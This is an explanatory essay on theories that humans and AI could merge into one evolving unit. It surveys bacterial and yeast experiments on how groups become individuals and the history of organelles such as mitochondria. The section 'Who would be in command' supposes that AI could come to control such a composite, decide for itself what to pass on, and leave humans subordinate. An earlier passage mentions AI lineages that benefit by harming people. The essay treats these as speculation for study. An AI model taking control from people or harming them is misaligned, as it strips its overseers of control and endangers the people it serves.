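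This answer shows that AI could become part of a composite faster than a hammer could, but not why a hammer would not qualify. In an October 2025 draft of his latest paper, Rainey argued that tools do not qualify because people have to remake them in every generation, so tools and their owners never form a line of parents and offspring. But a daughter can inherit her mother's hammer, and in the published version Rainey concedes that tools can outlast their makers. He argues instead that tools usually remain part of the environment, whereas an inherited AI would belong to the system through which a child develops. But the objection calls into question whether an inherited object counts as environment or as part of the child's development.

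A better reply, based on the thought experiment itself, is that a population of families with copied AIs could have a lot of heritable variation in its AIs for selection to act on, while a population of families with hammers has very little in its hammers. One family's hammer is much like another's and stores almost nothing about how its owner lived. A family's AI would store a great deal about how the family lived and would differ from the AI next door, and a device could copy it almost exactly.

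### One AI for the whole world

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine a single AI system embedded in institutions across the world, where it advises people and mediates between them. It does not reproduce, but it may modify its own code in response to what happens around it. Competition and economic pressure could produce such a system without anyone planning the whole.

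The paper starts with the influence that AI already has on what people "see, choose, believe, and do", through recommendations and larger decision-making systems. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of the paper, lists some early mechanisms. AI affects which partners people meet and what education and careers are open to them. People train AI with their behaviour, and the AI then changes how they behave. As people rely on AI for memory and decisions, they may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

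Rainey and Hochberg compare this with the origin of the complex cell, in which two microbes merged. Rainey wrote in a 2023 essay that the microbes probably went through a loose association and a long period of conflict first. In its summary of the paper, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology says people could handle reproduction and supply energy while AI acted as the information centre. The Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes humans as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

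The comparison with early complex cells works fairly well for the division of labour but badly for reproduction. There were many such cells, each with its own bacteria inside, and those that worked well left more cells like themselves. A single worldwide AI combined with all of humanity would have no competitors and no offspring, so natural selection could not act on it, however closely its parts worked together. Several rival systems, each serving a different part of humanity, would supply some variation, but for selection to act on them they would also have to produce new systems that resembled them.

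Influencing people's choices is not enough to make AI and humans one evolving individual. AI that affects who has children with whom will change which human genes become more common, but farming did this too, without making farmers and their wheat one organism.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) points out that human and artificial thinking can become more integrated without producing a new unit of selection, and that such a unit need not be a single mind. Shi ranks degrees of integration from ordinary tool use up to a shared record of events that person and machine both maintain, revise and use across many parts of life. Shi considers AI that helps organise a person's thinking already common and sees stable two-way routines emerging, but nobody has established a case of full integration.

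### A partner of our own making

Mitochondria descend from a once-independent organism, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore proposes another way for a transition to begin. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces something new from within itself that later becomes an inherited part of a new individual. The term describes where a part came from and is not meant to replace the division into fraternal and egalitarian transitions. The end result may look like a familiar kind of transition.

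Lineages often produce things that affect how the lineage later evolves. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the spare copy can take on a new job and change how the whole cell works. Language arose within human populations, and every generation learns it. The 2025 draft also mentions peroxisomes, small compartments that complex cells build from their own proteins, pass on when they divide, and have come to depend on. But in all these cases the new component has no evolutionary interests of its own, and no new individual results.

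Transmissible cancers are more independent. Most tumours die with the animal they arise in, but a few can spread to other animals. One passes between dogs, another causes facial tumours in Tasmanian devils, and several occur in shellfish such as clams and mussels. These cancer cells have outlived the animals they came from and have kept accumulating mutations under natural selection. A body's own tissue can therefore become a new evolving population, though one that lives as a parasite.

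An autogenic transition would require the product to take part in its host's reproduction. Rainey's closest example comes from experiments on microbes, in which mutants that exploited simple groups of cells ended up founding the next groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies. But the parts that joined in those experiments were cells of the same kind. There is no clear biological precedent for a lineage making a very different sort of thing and then reproducing together with it, which is what Rainey has in mind.

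The idea is still useful as a warning. A product is harder to notice than a partner that arrives from outside, because it looks like a tool, and people may go on thinking of it as one after it has become part of how they reproduce.

### Which kinds of AI could join

Rainey describes three routes to a composite, each with a different kind of AI.

| Kind of AI | How the AI continues | Does the composite reproduce? |
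|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI that serves many people | Companies retrain and update it | No |
| AI lineages that reproduce | Systems produce varied copies of themselves | Yes, if human and AI lineages become reliably linked |
| AI inherited in development | Parents pass it on to children | Yes |

Today's large language models broadly fit the description of lasting AI. Their developers retrain them and keep the changes that work, so improvements build up. Rainey compares this to the inheritance of acquired traits, but it happens within a single line that does not branch. In the 2025 draft, Rainey borrows a distinction between lasting and leaving descendants from W. Ford Doolittle, who has studied selection for persistence. Systems that last longer have more influence on human life. But even if the sturdiest of ten systems survives for a century, it never gives rise to a population of human–AI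 composites in which selection could favour the better ones and build on them.

A borderline case would arise if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. The success of human families would then depend on a lasting AI partner, and selection might begin to act on the combination. According to the draft, this could give the composite a rudimentary heredity. According to the published paper, such a society would be edging toward a transition but would remain largely outside full individuality unless the composite itself reproduced. The published paper's caution seems right, because if the same system served everyone, families would not differ in what they inherited from it.

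AI lineages that reproduce would make the parallel with the complex cell much closer, because both partners would have their own descendants from the start. If each did better with the other, their interests could gradually align. If their interests diverged instead, people would need ways to detect and punish AI lineages that benefited by harming people, or to choose better partners. Reproduction alone would not be enough to form one individual, because AI lineages could also compete with people or ignore them. Human families and AI lineages would have to stay together from one generation to the next. Rainey adds that it may be hard to decide what counts as reproduction when engineers design some of the changes.

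Inherited AI generalizes the 2023 thought experiment, and Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The draft concedes that the original example of a device for every child was naive, and suggests other ways an AI could become necessary for normal development. A child might receive a neural implant, a system locked to the child's identity, or an AI provided by an institution. All of these depend on a stable rule that gives children the AI that developed alongside their own parents.

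Human-AI composites could therefore produce new composites that resemble their parents more than they resemble other composites. This could happen if an independent lineage of reproducing AI becomes tied to human families, or if families pass on AI that humans made. A lasting AI shared by everyone cannot produce this pattern of resemblance.

### Firms that found new firms

The 2026 paper also considers composites made of whole organisations. Businesses differ and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. Much of what makes a firm distinctive is in the habits and memories of its staff, which are hard to copy. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short abstract from the University of Vienna, Schönfeldt explains that training people and transferring a firm's structure takes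 too many resources to happen regularly.

AI agents could make it much cheaper for a firm to copy itself. They would work alongside the staff and learn the firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. The firm could then copy the agents to a new site, where they would help to hire and train people for the jobs that still needed humans. The new firm would resemble the original because it would start with the same agents. Firms that earned more could found more new firms. Schönfeldt calls an organisation of this kind a Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisation, and suggests that political and religious organisations might develop in the same way.

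Rainey credits Schönfeldt with ideas about how business structures could act as scaffolds. The October 2025 draft did not discuss firms. Both treatments are theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary.

Such composites could evolve much faster than families with inherited AI. A firm could found another within months, and no law would have to compel it, because the market would reward firms that did. Restaurant chains already open branches by following a manual, but unlike in Schönfeldt's organisations, a head office usually keeps the branches alike and decides where the next one will open. Evolution would require branches to found further branches and pass on their own peculiarities.

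Rainey thinks such firms would tend to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines and decisions. This is plausible, since a firm whose staff ignored the copied routines would not copy itself reliably.

It is much less clear that the people would become parts in the way mitochondria did. A new firm would recruit its employees, much as each new squid has to acquire its luminous bacteria, rather than take on the children of the old firm's employees. Its employees would also go on having children outside the firm. Schönfeldt argues that a firm's competitive advantage increases the evolutionary fitness of the individuals inside it, but people who work for a successful firm earn more money and do not necessarily have more children. So the argument gives a fairly good reason to think organisations could evolve by natural selection, and a weaker one to think humans would lose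 the ability to reproduce independently.

### What Rainey predicts

Rainey's claims have become more cautious. In the 2023 paper, Rainey called unions between humans and AI likely and "imminently realizable", and thought they might emerge without anyone intending them. Since the paper gives no date, the phrase is best read as a claim that the necessary ingredients already exist. In the essay from the same year, Rainey worried that what sounds like science fiction is closer than people think.

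The later work is mostly about what could happen. When the paper with Hochberg appeared, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology described its idea as still speculative and added that the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. The 2026 paper also calls its analysis of humans and AI speculative, and the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the paper "does not predict that this will happen".

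All of this work predicts that selection will act on human–AI composites if they ever meet Lewontin's conditions. Rainey also predicts that selection will then align the partners' reproduction and make them more dependent on each other. This second prediction is based on other transitions, and it could be wrong even if the composites evolved, because a partnership can remain stable at a moderate level of cooperation.

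Several groups planned meetings on the subject for the autumn of 2026. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, a working group met there in September to discuss symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms into new forms of life, as a way to think about humans and AI. Google paid for part of the meeting, and the group plans to write a position paper. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* announced an October gathering at Harvard, whose topics included what evidence would show that a new kind of individual is emerging. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology announced a November workshop in Plön, but no results had appeared by early December.

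### Who would be in command

Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that humans would remain in charge of a human-AI composite, even though they built the AI. Selection on a composite favours whatever arrangement leaves the most descendants, regardless of which partner came first or made the other. Control would go to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, and that part might be the AI.

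The complex cell is again the precedent, because its two founders did not end up as equals. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the mitochondrion. Rainey writes that humans could likewise find themselves in "an essential but subordinate role". The 2023 essay presents this as a personal concern, and the 2026 paper as a possibility.

The complex cell shows that partners can end up unequal, but it does not show a maker losing control to its product, because the bacterium that became the mitochondrion did not create the archaeon. If the archaeon was the host that took the bacterium in, as many biologists think, the partner that began the union also ended up in control.

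The outcome for people would probably depend on who controls the copying. In the thought experiment about families, humans have the children and write the law that determines which AI each child receives, so they start out controlling how both parts of the composite reproduce. They would lose that control if AI systems began to decide for themselves what to pass on, which Rainey regards as a likely result of more sophisticated algorithms. People in the firms that Schönfeldt describes would start from a weaker position, because the AI would already hold the routines that each new firm inherits and could help choose the people who join it.

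## Laboratory and model evidence on how wholes form

Microbes go through many generations in a few weeks, so biologists can use them to test whether outside conditions can turn loose groups into units of selection. Experiments have confirmed fairly well that they can. Rainey also expects such groups to evolve until they no longer need the outside conditions. The evidence for that comes mostly from computer models, although one line of bacteria has become partly independent of those conditions.

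### How a pond selects among groups

In Rainey's pond, mats of bacteria grow around separate reeds, and when a mat sinks, a cell from another mat starts its replacement. Cells within a mat compete every time they divide, perhaps once an hour. The reeds add a slower competition between mats, which occurs only when a mat dies and leaves its reed empty.

A mathematical model by Black, Bourrat and Rainey shows how the two kinds of competition interact. According to *Individuality Through Ecology*, the model's cells live on separate patches of food, die when the food runs out, and occasionally scatter to empty patches. One cell colonises each patch, and patches with more living cells when scattering happens colonise more new ones. If cells scatter early, while food is plentiful, fast growers colonise most of the new patches. If they scatter late, slow growers colonise most of them, because fast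 growers have already used up their food and begun to starve. This happens even though slow growers lose to fast growers whenever the two share a patch.

The slow growers sacrifice nothing in the long run. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes their situation as a trade-off between doing well within a patch and reaching new ones.

One version of the model adds helper cells, which can neither reproduce nor scatter, much like the cells of a body that die with it. Helpers that gave no benefit disappeared. When helpers made it easier for other cells to scatter, and scattering came late, they spread until about 15 per cent of reproduction events produced one. So a simple division of labour can evolve in groups that can reproduce only in the way their surroundings provide. The groups are still not organisms, because without the gaps between patches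 they would immediately merge into a single population of cells.

### A worked example of the stochastic corrector

Selection among groups has to overcome competition within them, and the stochastic corrector model explains how it can. A hypothetical example with very small numbers is enough to show the effect.

Suppose a primitive cell needs one copy of gene A and one copy of gene B. Before the cell divides, A multiplies into three copies but B into only two. Each of the two daughter cells then receives two of the five genes at random, and the fifth is lost. Of the ten possible pairs of genes, six contain an A and a B, three contain two As, and one contains two Bs. So 100 working cells will produce 200 daughters. On average, 120 of these will have both genes, 60 will have only A, and 20 will have only B.

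B's share of the genes has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. If all daughters were equally likely to divide, cells with both genes would make up 60 per cent of the population after one generation, 36 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after ten. But daughters that lack a gene cannot grow. If there is room for 100 cells, 100 of the 120 daughters with both genes will fill it, and B's share returns to 50 per cent. This repeats every generation, so B survives indefinitely even though A copies itself faster.

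Selection among groups has a limit, because it can keep only the good combinations that chance provides. If A made five copies for every two of B, 100 cells would leave only about 95 complete daughters, and the population would shrink until it died out.

Szathmáry adds that the model helps explain why genes joined together on chromosomes. If A and B were linked and the cell made two copies of the linked pair, all 200 daughters would be complete. Linked cells would outgrow unlinked ones even if they took three times as long to divide. Rainey's prediction that partners will become more closely tied relies on the same effect.

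### The red and green bacteria

Rainey reports an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested selection among groups of bacteria. They used two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in the colour of their fluorescent protein, one green and the other red. An even mixture of the two looks yellow.

The researchers put even mixtures into 60 small wells of a plastic plate, each holding a separate community. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each community they kept, and used each sample to start one of 60 new communities in fresh wells. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or 70 days. In a control, they chose the 30 communities at random.

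In the control, green cells took over every community, because they grew faster than red ones. When the researchers selected for yellow, the communities were still yellow after 35 cycles. The variation that selection needed arose by chance, as in the stochastic corrector. If 100 cells are drawn from an even mixture, the number of green ones will be below 45 or above 55 about three times in ten. Some new communities therefore started with extra red cells, which made up for the faster growth of the green ones.

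The experiment is good evidence that selection among communities can defeat selection within them, but not that the communities became individuals. Rainey does not report that red and green cells evolved any interaction, such as sticking together or limiting each other's growth, that would have kept a community yellow by itself. The paper predicts only that further selection would favour such changes. As far as the results show, the communities stayed yellow because the researchers kept discarding the ones that did not. Being yellow helped the bacteria only because the researchers had decided to reward it.

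### Communities that correct themselves

Rainey's prediction comes from a computer model. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells, each founded by 15 cells, over 10,000 community generations. At the end of each generation, the program removed the 200 communities furthest from purple, an even mixture of the two colours, and replaced them with offspring of the others. Mutations could change how fast cells grew and how strongly they competed with cells of the other colour.

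Red cells grew faster at first. When the program removed communities at random, purple communities disappeared within ten generations. When it selected for purple, nearly all the early communities were much too red, and the population survived only because the program kept the least red of them. Purple then became more common, and the average community reached an even mixture by about generation 7,000.

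By that time, the cells had evolved to correct the mixture themselves. Both colours grew fast enough to fill their community before the generation ended, so the final numbers depended more on crowding than on how fast each colour grew. Red cells stopped growing once there were enough of them, whatever the blue cells did, while blue cells adjusted to the number of red ones. Communities that started with too little red became redder as they grew, and those that started with too much became bluer. Doulcier and colleagues call this a developmental corrector, because a developing body can also reach its normal adult form from a range of starting points.

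They then stopped selecting for colour. Communities of the original cells were down to one colour of cell in fewer than ten generations, while evolved communities stayed close to purple. If cells continued to mutate, the evolved communities kept their colour for more than 200 generations but eventually lost the ability to correct it.

Rainey cites this as a case of heredity that survives the removal of the scaffold, but the simulation removed only part of the scaffold. The cells still lived in separate compartments, and the program still moved samples of them to new compartments in every generation. The model shows that groups can evolve reliable heredity, but not that they can evolve their own boundaries or way of reproducing.

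The corrector also does not always evolve. A community may lose one colour before any useful mutation appears. If generations are too short for cells to crowd one another, selection favours the fastest-growing cells.

### When the scaffold can come down

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) presents another model, which shows what happens when the outside conditions change back. Cells live on patches with limited food, and each time a cell feeds, it either divides or leaves for another patch. If cells leave with a fixed probability, that probability evolves to suit the size of the patches and evolves back when the patches return to their old size, so the scaffold has no lasting effect.

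The outcome can be different if cells respond to the presence of other cells. On small patches, selection favours cells that divide when they are alone and leave when they are not, which wastes no food. On large patches, fully coordinated cells do best, but this behaviour cannot evolve from scratch because half-coordinated cells do worse than uncoordinated ones. If the patches shrink for long enough, the cells become well coordinated and stay that way after the patches grow again. If the patches grow again too soon, the cells usually go back to their old behaviour.

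If the same logic applied to people, a law that made every child inherit a parent's AI could have a permanent effect after its repeal, but only under fairly demanding conditions. Living with an inherited AI and living without one would both have to be stable once the law was gone. While in force, the law would have to make living without one unstable, and it would have to last until most families were well past the awkward stage in between. Doulcier and colleagues have no data on real organisms in this paper, let alone on people, but in their model, waiting is not always enough to make a scaffold unnecessary.

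It also has a result that favours Rainey. In a simulation with patches of many sizes, coordinated cells evolved only on the smaller ones and then spread to the larger ones, where they replaced the original type. So the right conditions do not have to be common, and may be needed in only one place.

### Cheats that became seeds

The best experimental case of a group taking over part of its scaffold's role comes from *Pseudomonas* mats like those in the pond. Some mutants of this bacterium make a glue that holds cells together at the surface of a broth, where there is oxygen. Further mutations produce cheats, which live in the mat without making glue and eventually cause it to collapse. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) used the cheats as seeds for the next mats.

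One glue-making cell founded each mat in a glass vial. After six days, the mat had to be intact and contain some cheats. The researchers moved these cheats to a new vial and gave them three days to produce glue-makers again, one of which founded the next mat. At first, every change from one type to the other needed a chance mutation. In a trial with 120 separate lines, all died out by the sixth generation.

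The main experiment divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it, so that successful lines could reproduce. About five lines per population were replaced in each generation. After ten generations, the lines had become better at producing new mats, but each mat contained fewer cells than their ancestors' mats. The success of a line no longer matched the short-term success of its cells.

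A comparison experiment suggests that the two-stage life cycle was responsible. In it, the researchers discarded the cheats and founded every new vial with glue-makers. The lines improved here too, but their cells also improved, by enough to explain the improvement in the lines.

The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. One of its genes for making glue contains a run of seven identical DNA letters, and a mutation in a DNA repair gene caused the bacteria to gain or lose letters there unusually often. An extra letter turned the glue off, and losing it turned the glue back on, so the line could go from mat to seed and back without waiting for a rare mutation. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues restored the repair gene, the line became much worse at switching. Only one of the 120 lines evolved the switch, but its descendants took over their population of eight lines.

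This is progress towards an individual that runs its own life cycle, but the line still depended heavily on the researchers, who provided the vials, moved the cells and picked out the right type at each stage.

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took this line through ten more generations, both with its switch and with the switch disabled. In ordinary vials, lines with the switch seldom died out, while those without it often did. In wider vials, where mats collapse more easily, the lines without a switch would all have died out by the third generation if one of them had not evolved a new switch through a different repair gene. By the end, every surviving line in that group descended from that one.

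The lines that started with the switch and stayed in ordinary vials had the easiest conditions, and their performance declined. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that so few lines were dying that selection among them was weak, so selection within lines could undo earlier gains. If they are right, a group can begin to lose what makes it an individual when competition between groups becomes too mild.

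### Snowflake yeast

Yeast experiments have produced much larger groups. William Ratcliff and colleagues reported in 2012 that single-celled yeast can evolve into clusters in the laboratory. They selected the yeast that sank fastest through a liquid, and clusters sink faster than single cells. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, clusters can evolve in as little as seven days. A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* is enough to keep daughter cells attached to their mothers, forming branching clusters that look like snowflakes.

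Snowflake yeast clusters reproduce because of their shape, so they did not have to evolve a separate way of doing it. As a cluster grows, strain builds up between the cells until a piece breaks off and becomes a new cluster. The cells in that piece all descend from one cell, so they are nearly identical genetically and there is little conflict among them. In experiments with bacterial mats, researchers needed glass vials and a careful transfer scheme to achieve something similar.

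The result also holds in a second yeast species. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution* describes snowflake clusters in *Kluyveromyces lactis*, with mutations in *ACE2* in every line.

*Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes a long-term experiment that started with yeast that grew in snowflake-shaped clusters because researchers had deleted the gene *ACE2*. Five populations each grew in 10 millilitres of broth, and each day for 600 days the researchers selected the clusters that settled fastest. Bozdag and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, report that clusters in this experiment became about 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. Part of the explanation is Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Changes in how it acts on those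 proteins can give clusters new features that their offspring inherit.

*Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes selection for sinking as an effective way to select for size, and stresses that it is not meant to copy any particular pressure in nature. The yeast experiments therefore show how far groups can evolve when selection favors larger size, but not how often it does.

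### Partners of different kinds

Yeast clusters and bacterial mats consist of close relatives, so they model fraternal transitions. Even the red and green bacteria were the same organism in two colours. A human–AI composite would be egalitarian because it would join unlike partners, and experiments on such partners have produced much less impressive results.

Communities of many species can respond to selection. Doulcier and colleagues describe two experiments from 2000 in which Swenson and colleagues selected whole communities of soil microbes, for their effect on plant growth in one and for how well they broke down a pollutant in the other. Both traits changed significantly under selection. But the researchers pooled the chosen communities before founding new ones, so no community had a single parent, which makes it hard to say how the improvement passed from one generation to the next.

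Nobody has watched two free-living bacteria that exchange chemicals form a permanent physical partnership, so Krishnan, Zachar and colleagues (2026) modelled the process mathematically in *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*. In their model, a host produces waste that slows its own growth, and a second microbe feeds on this waste. Then a mutant host appears that can hold the second microbe on its surface. The mutant absorbs less food because its partners cover part of its surface, but they protect it from the waste.

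If the protection is worth more than the lost food, mutant hosts replace the ordinary ones. Under stricter conditions, the second microbe also stops living on its own, and only attached pairs remain. The model is relevant to Rainey's argument because dependence can develop in it between very different partners, even when only one feeds on what the other makes. But its numerical values do not come from real microbes. It also tracks population sizes, not lines of descent, so it explains how partners could come to need each other but not how a pair could pass on its distinctive traits to new pairs.

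### From microbes to people

Rainey writes that the red and green experiment and the model of self-correcting communities show what to expect of people and AI. This claim is justified in a limited sense. The experiments and models establish that outside conditions can be enough to make groups meet Lewontin's conditions, so that selection acts on them. The argument does not require the parts to be bacteria or to want the result, so a rule about passing on AI could in principle do the same for human–AI composites.

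This work cannot show whether anyone will create such conditions. In the laboratory, researchers decided which communities reproduced and bacteria could not leave their wells, whereas people can change their AI, ignore a law or vote to repeal it.

Rainey describes a scaffold for humans that he thinks would never become self-sustaining. A state could assign everyone to a closed group, forbid marriage outside it, and make successful groups split in two and replace the unsuccessful ones. Selection would then act on the groups, but their members would be genetically mixed and would gain by breaking costly rules, so the state would have to enforce the arrangement forever. Rainey is more optimistic about pairs of humans and AI, but no experiment has yet tested whether such different partners could eventually do without a scaffold.

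The experiments also do not show that the conditions would last. Hammerschmidt and colleagues kept their bacteria under the same rules for ten generations of mats, which took 140 days. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and a rule about inherited AI would have to stay in force through every change of government and technology in that time.

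## What became of the parts in earlier transitions

Laboratory experiments on bacteria and yeast have run for months or a few years, too short a time to show what eventually happens to units that become parts. The history of life offers much longer cases, such as mitochondria, which have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years. These cases help to judge Rainey's concern that humans could end up in a subordinate role, and the bleaker possibility that they would become vestigial.

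A subordinate part still does work that the whole needs, but under the whole's control. A vestigial part persists after losing most or all of its function, like the eyes of a cave fish that lives in permanent darkness. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to be smaller and simpler than their independent ancestors. A practical test is whether the whole would be worse off without the part. A blind cave fish would be no worse off without its eyes.

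### How a bacterium became an organelle

The mitochondrion is an organelle, a specialised body inside a cell, that has lost nearly all the genes of its free-living ancestor. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, report that between 1,000 and 3,000 genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus as the bacterium became an early organelle. The human mitochondrial genome now has 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins. A human mitochondrion needs more than 1,100 different proteins, so about 99 per cent of them come from genes in the nucleus.

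The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion. Many carry a short sequence that acts as an address label, and protein complexes in the mitochondrion's two membranes recognise the label and pull the protein in. Very different kinds of complex cells share much of this machinery, which suggests that it arose only once. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter, offers protein import as a way to tell an organelle from an endosymbiont (an organism that lives inside another's cells), because an organelle relies on proteins from its host for more than nutrition.

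Nuclear genes also control how mitochondria multiply. In human cells, they encode both the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA and the protein that forms a ring around a mitochondrion and squeezes it in two.

Gene loss alone would not show that the mitochondrion is subordinate. According to *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, bacteria that become parasites and can live only inside other cells may lose up to 95 per cent of their genes. These parasites depend on their hosts but do no work for them. By contrast, the cell supplies the mitochondrion's proteins, controls its division and, in nearly all species, would die without it. The mitochondrion is therefore subordinate but essential, rather than vestigial.

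### Mitosomes and a cell without mitochondria

Some mitochondria have come much closer to being vestigial. Many single-celled organisms live where there is little oxygen, so they cannot produce energy the way human mitochondria do. Their mitochondria have shrunk to various degrees. Some still make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, by a simpler method. The most reduced, called mitosomes, make no ATP. They also have no genes of their own and get all their proteins from the rest of the cell. *Evidence for an Independent Hydrogenosome-to-Mitosome Transition in the CL3 Lineage of Fornicates* gives the gut parasite *Giardia* as an example of an organism with mitosomes.

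Cells with mitosomes still need them, usually because mitosomes assemble iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins contain. Karnkowska and Hampl think that the mitosome in *Giardia* still makes these clusters only because the lineage has not evolved another way to make them. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* seems to make its clusters elsewhere in the cell, and its mitosome probably survives because it produces sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts.

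A part can be both vestigial and essential. Mitosomes, for example, are remnants of organelles that once supplied the cell with energy, but they still do work the cell cannot survive without.

One group of microbes appears to have lost its mitochondria altogether. In 2016 Karnkowska, Hampl and other researchers reported the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, and found none of the genes that normally indicate a mitochondrion. Similar searches easily found the genes for other typical structures of complex cells, so the method was probably not at fault. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to two related species and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago. A single convincing mitochondrial protein would overturn this conclusion,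 but several kinds of search have failed to find one.

The loss probably took several steps. An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for making iron–sulphur clusters outside the mitochondrion, so the organelle no longer had to make them. In free-living relatives, the organelle's only remaining essential function appears to be supplying methyl groups (small chemical units) for a cycle of reactions elsewhere in the cell. *Monocercomonoides* and its gut-dwelling relatives lack this cycle. Novák and colleagues suggest that life inside animals may have made the cycle unnecessary, which would have left the organelle with no essential function.

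Nobody has found a lineage that keeps mitochondria with no function, and Karnkowska and Hampl reason that cells would have no reason to maintain them. If so, a part can become very small and still be safe until something else does its work, at which point it may disappear. Replacement is therefore a more realistic danger for humans who become parts of machine culture than lasting as useless remnants, although the evidence comes from only one known loss of mitochondria.

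### Genes, body cells and insect workers

Other parts have lost different things. Wilmsen and Kost distinguish between having a working body and being able to evolve as a lineage. A free-living bacterium has both. A gene evolves as a lineage but can do nothing without a cell around it, while a sterile worker bee has a working body but leaves no descendants.

Genes on a chromosome are a mild case of subordination. The cell normally copies the whole chromosome once each time it divides, so a gene cannot outnumber its neighbours by being copied faster. Szathmáry calls the chromosome a "conflict-mediating institution" because it ties the success of each gene to that of the cell. Genes no longer reproduce separately, but they still carry most of what a parent passes on to its offspring, and they are probably the most influential parts in any of the transitions.

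Body cells and insect workers lost more. A skin cell dies without contributing to the next generation. Insect workers gather food, defend the nest and raise the young, and in some species they have no ovaries. A body without skin or a colony without workers would soon die, so these parts are not vestigial either.

Most of these parts have lost the capacity to evolve for themselves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this loss "de-Darwinization" in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Lewontin's conditions hold to varying degrees, and when a larger whole evolves, they usually weaken among its parts.

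The cells of a human body are so closely related that selection has little variation to act on. Early in development, the body also sets aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm. A liver cell's line ends when the body dies, no matter how well the cell divides. Whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mostly on its position in the embryo, and much less on its own qualities.

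A part can lose the capacity to evolve and still be complex and useful. A nerve cell in the brain can live for decades and make thousands of connections, but it will never give rise to a new body. By analogy, people inside a human–AI composite could remain clever and valuable while natural selection acted mainly on the composite.

### Do parts become simpler?

Daniel McShea has argued that parts also tend to lose internal complexity, which he measures by counting the kinds of smaller parts they contain. On his account, an independent cell has to feed itself, move, defend itself and reproduce, while a cell in a body can leave most of these tasks to other cells and do without the parts needed for them.

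McShea (2002), in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, tested this by comparing cells from animals and land plants with protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms with complex cells. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, gives the averages, which come from published descriptions and electron microscope pictures. They leave out a standard set of structures, including mitochondria, that McShea assumed every cell had unless a description stated otherwise.

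| Cells | Number in sample | Average kinds of part beyond the standard set |
|---|---|---|
| Protists | 26 | 5.54 |
| Choanoflagellates, close relatives of animals | 5 | 4.60 |
| Green algae, close relatives of land plants | 10 | 3.90 |
| Animal cells | 30 | 2.77 |
| Land plant cells | 18 | 2.44 |

Animal cells had half as many extra kinds of part as protists. Comparisons with close relatives are more informative, because close relatives are likely to differ in fewer unrelated ways. Animal cells had about 40 per cent fewer than choanoflagellates, and land plant cells about 37 per cent fewer than green algae. All these differences were statistically significant, and they remained when McShea excluded structures that might not count as separate parts. In an extreme case, human red blood cells have lost all their internal structures.

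However, the samples are small, and the counts depend on what earlier researchers chose to photograph and describe. The counts are also averages, so they do not show that every cell in a body is simple.

McShea found a similar pattern one level up, in bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies. In colonies whose members differ more from one another, each member has fewer kinds of anatomical part on average. The evidence from insects is looser. Larger colonies with more castes have smaller individuals, and each caste typically has a narrower range of behaviour. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) adds that specialised insect castes have smaller brains.

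The most obvious explanation is that natural selection removes features that take resources to maintain and no longer do anything. McShea finds this plausible but admits there is no positive evidence for it. A related process may occur without a larger individual. Some ocean bacteria have lost genes for making useful substances, perhaps because enough of those substances leak out of neighbouring species.

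Simpler parts may also be less dangerous. A part that can pursue its own advantage can destroy the whole, so selection on wholes may favour parts with fewer options. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a trade-off between intelligent units, which may be more useful, and simple ones, which are easier to control. McShea calls the general outcome "machinification", in which the parts become reliable and efficient in a stable setting but lose the flexibility to cope with a new one.

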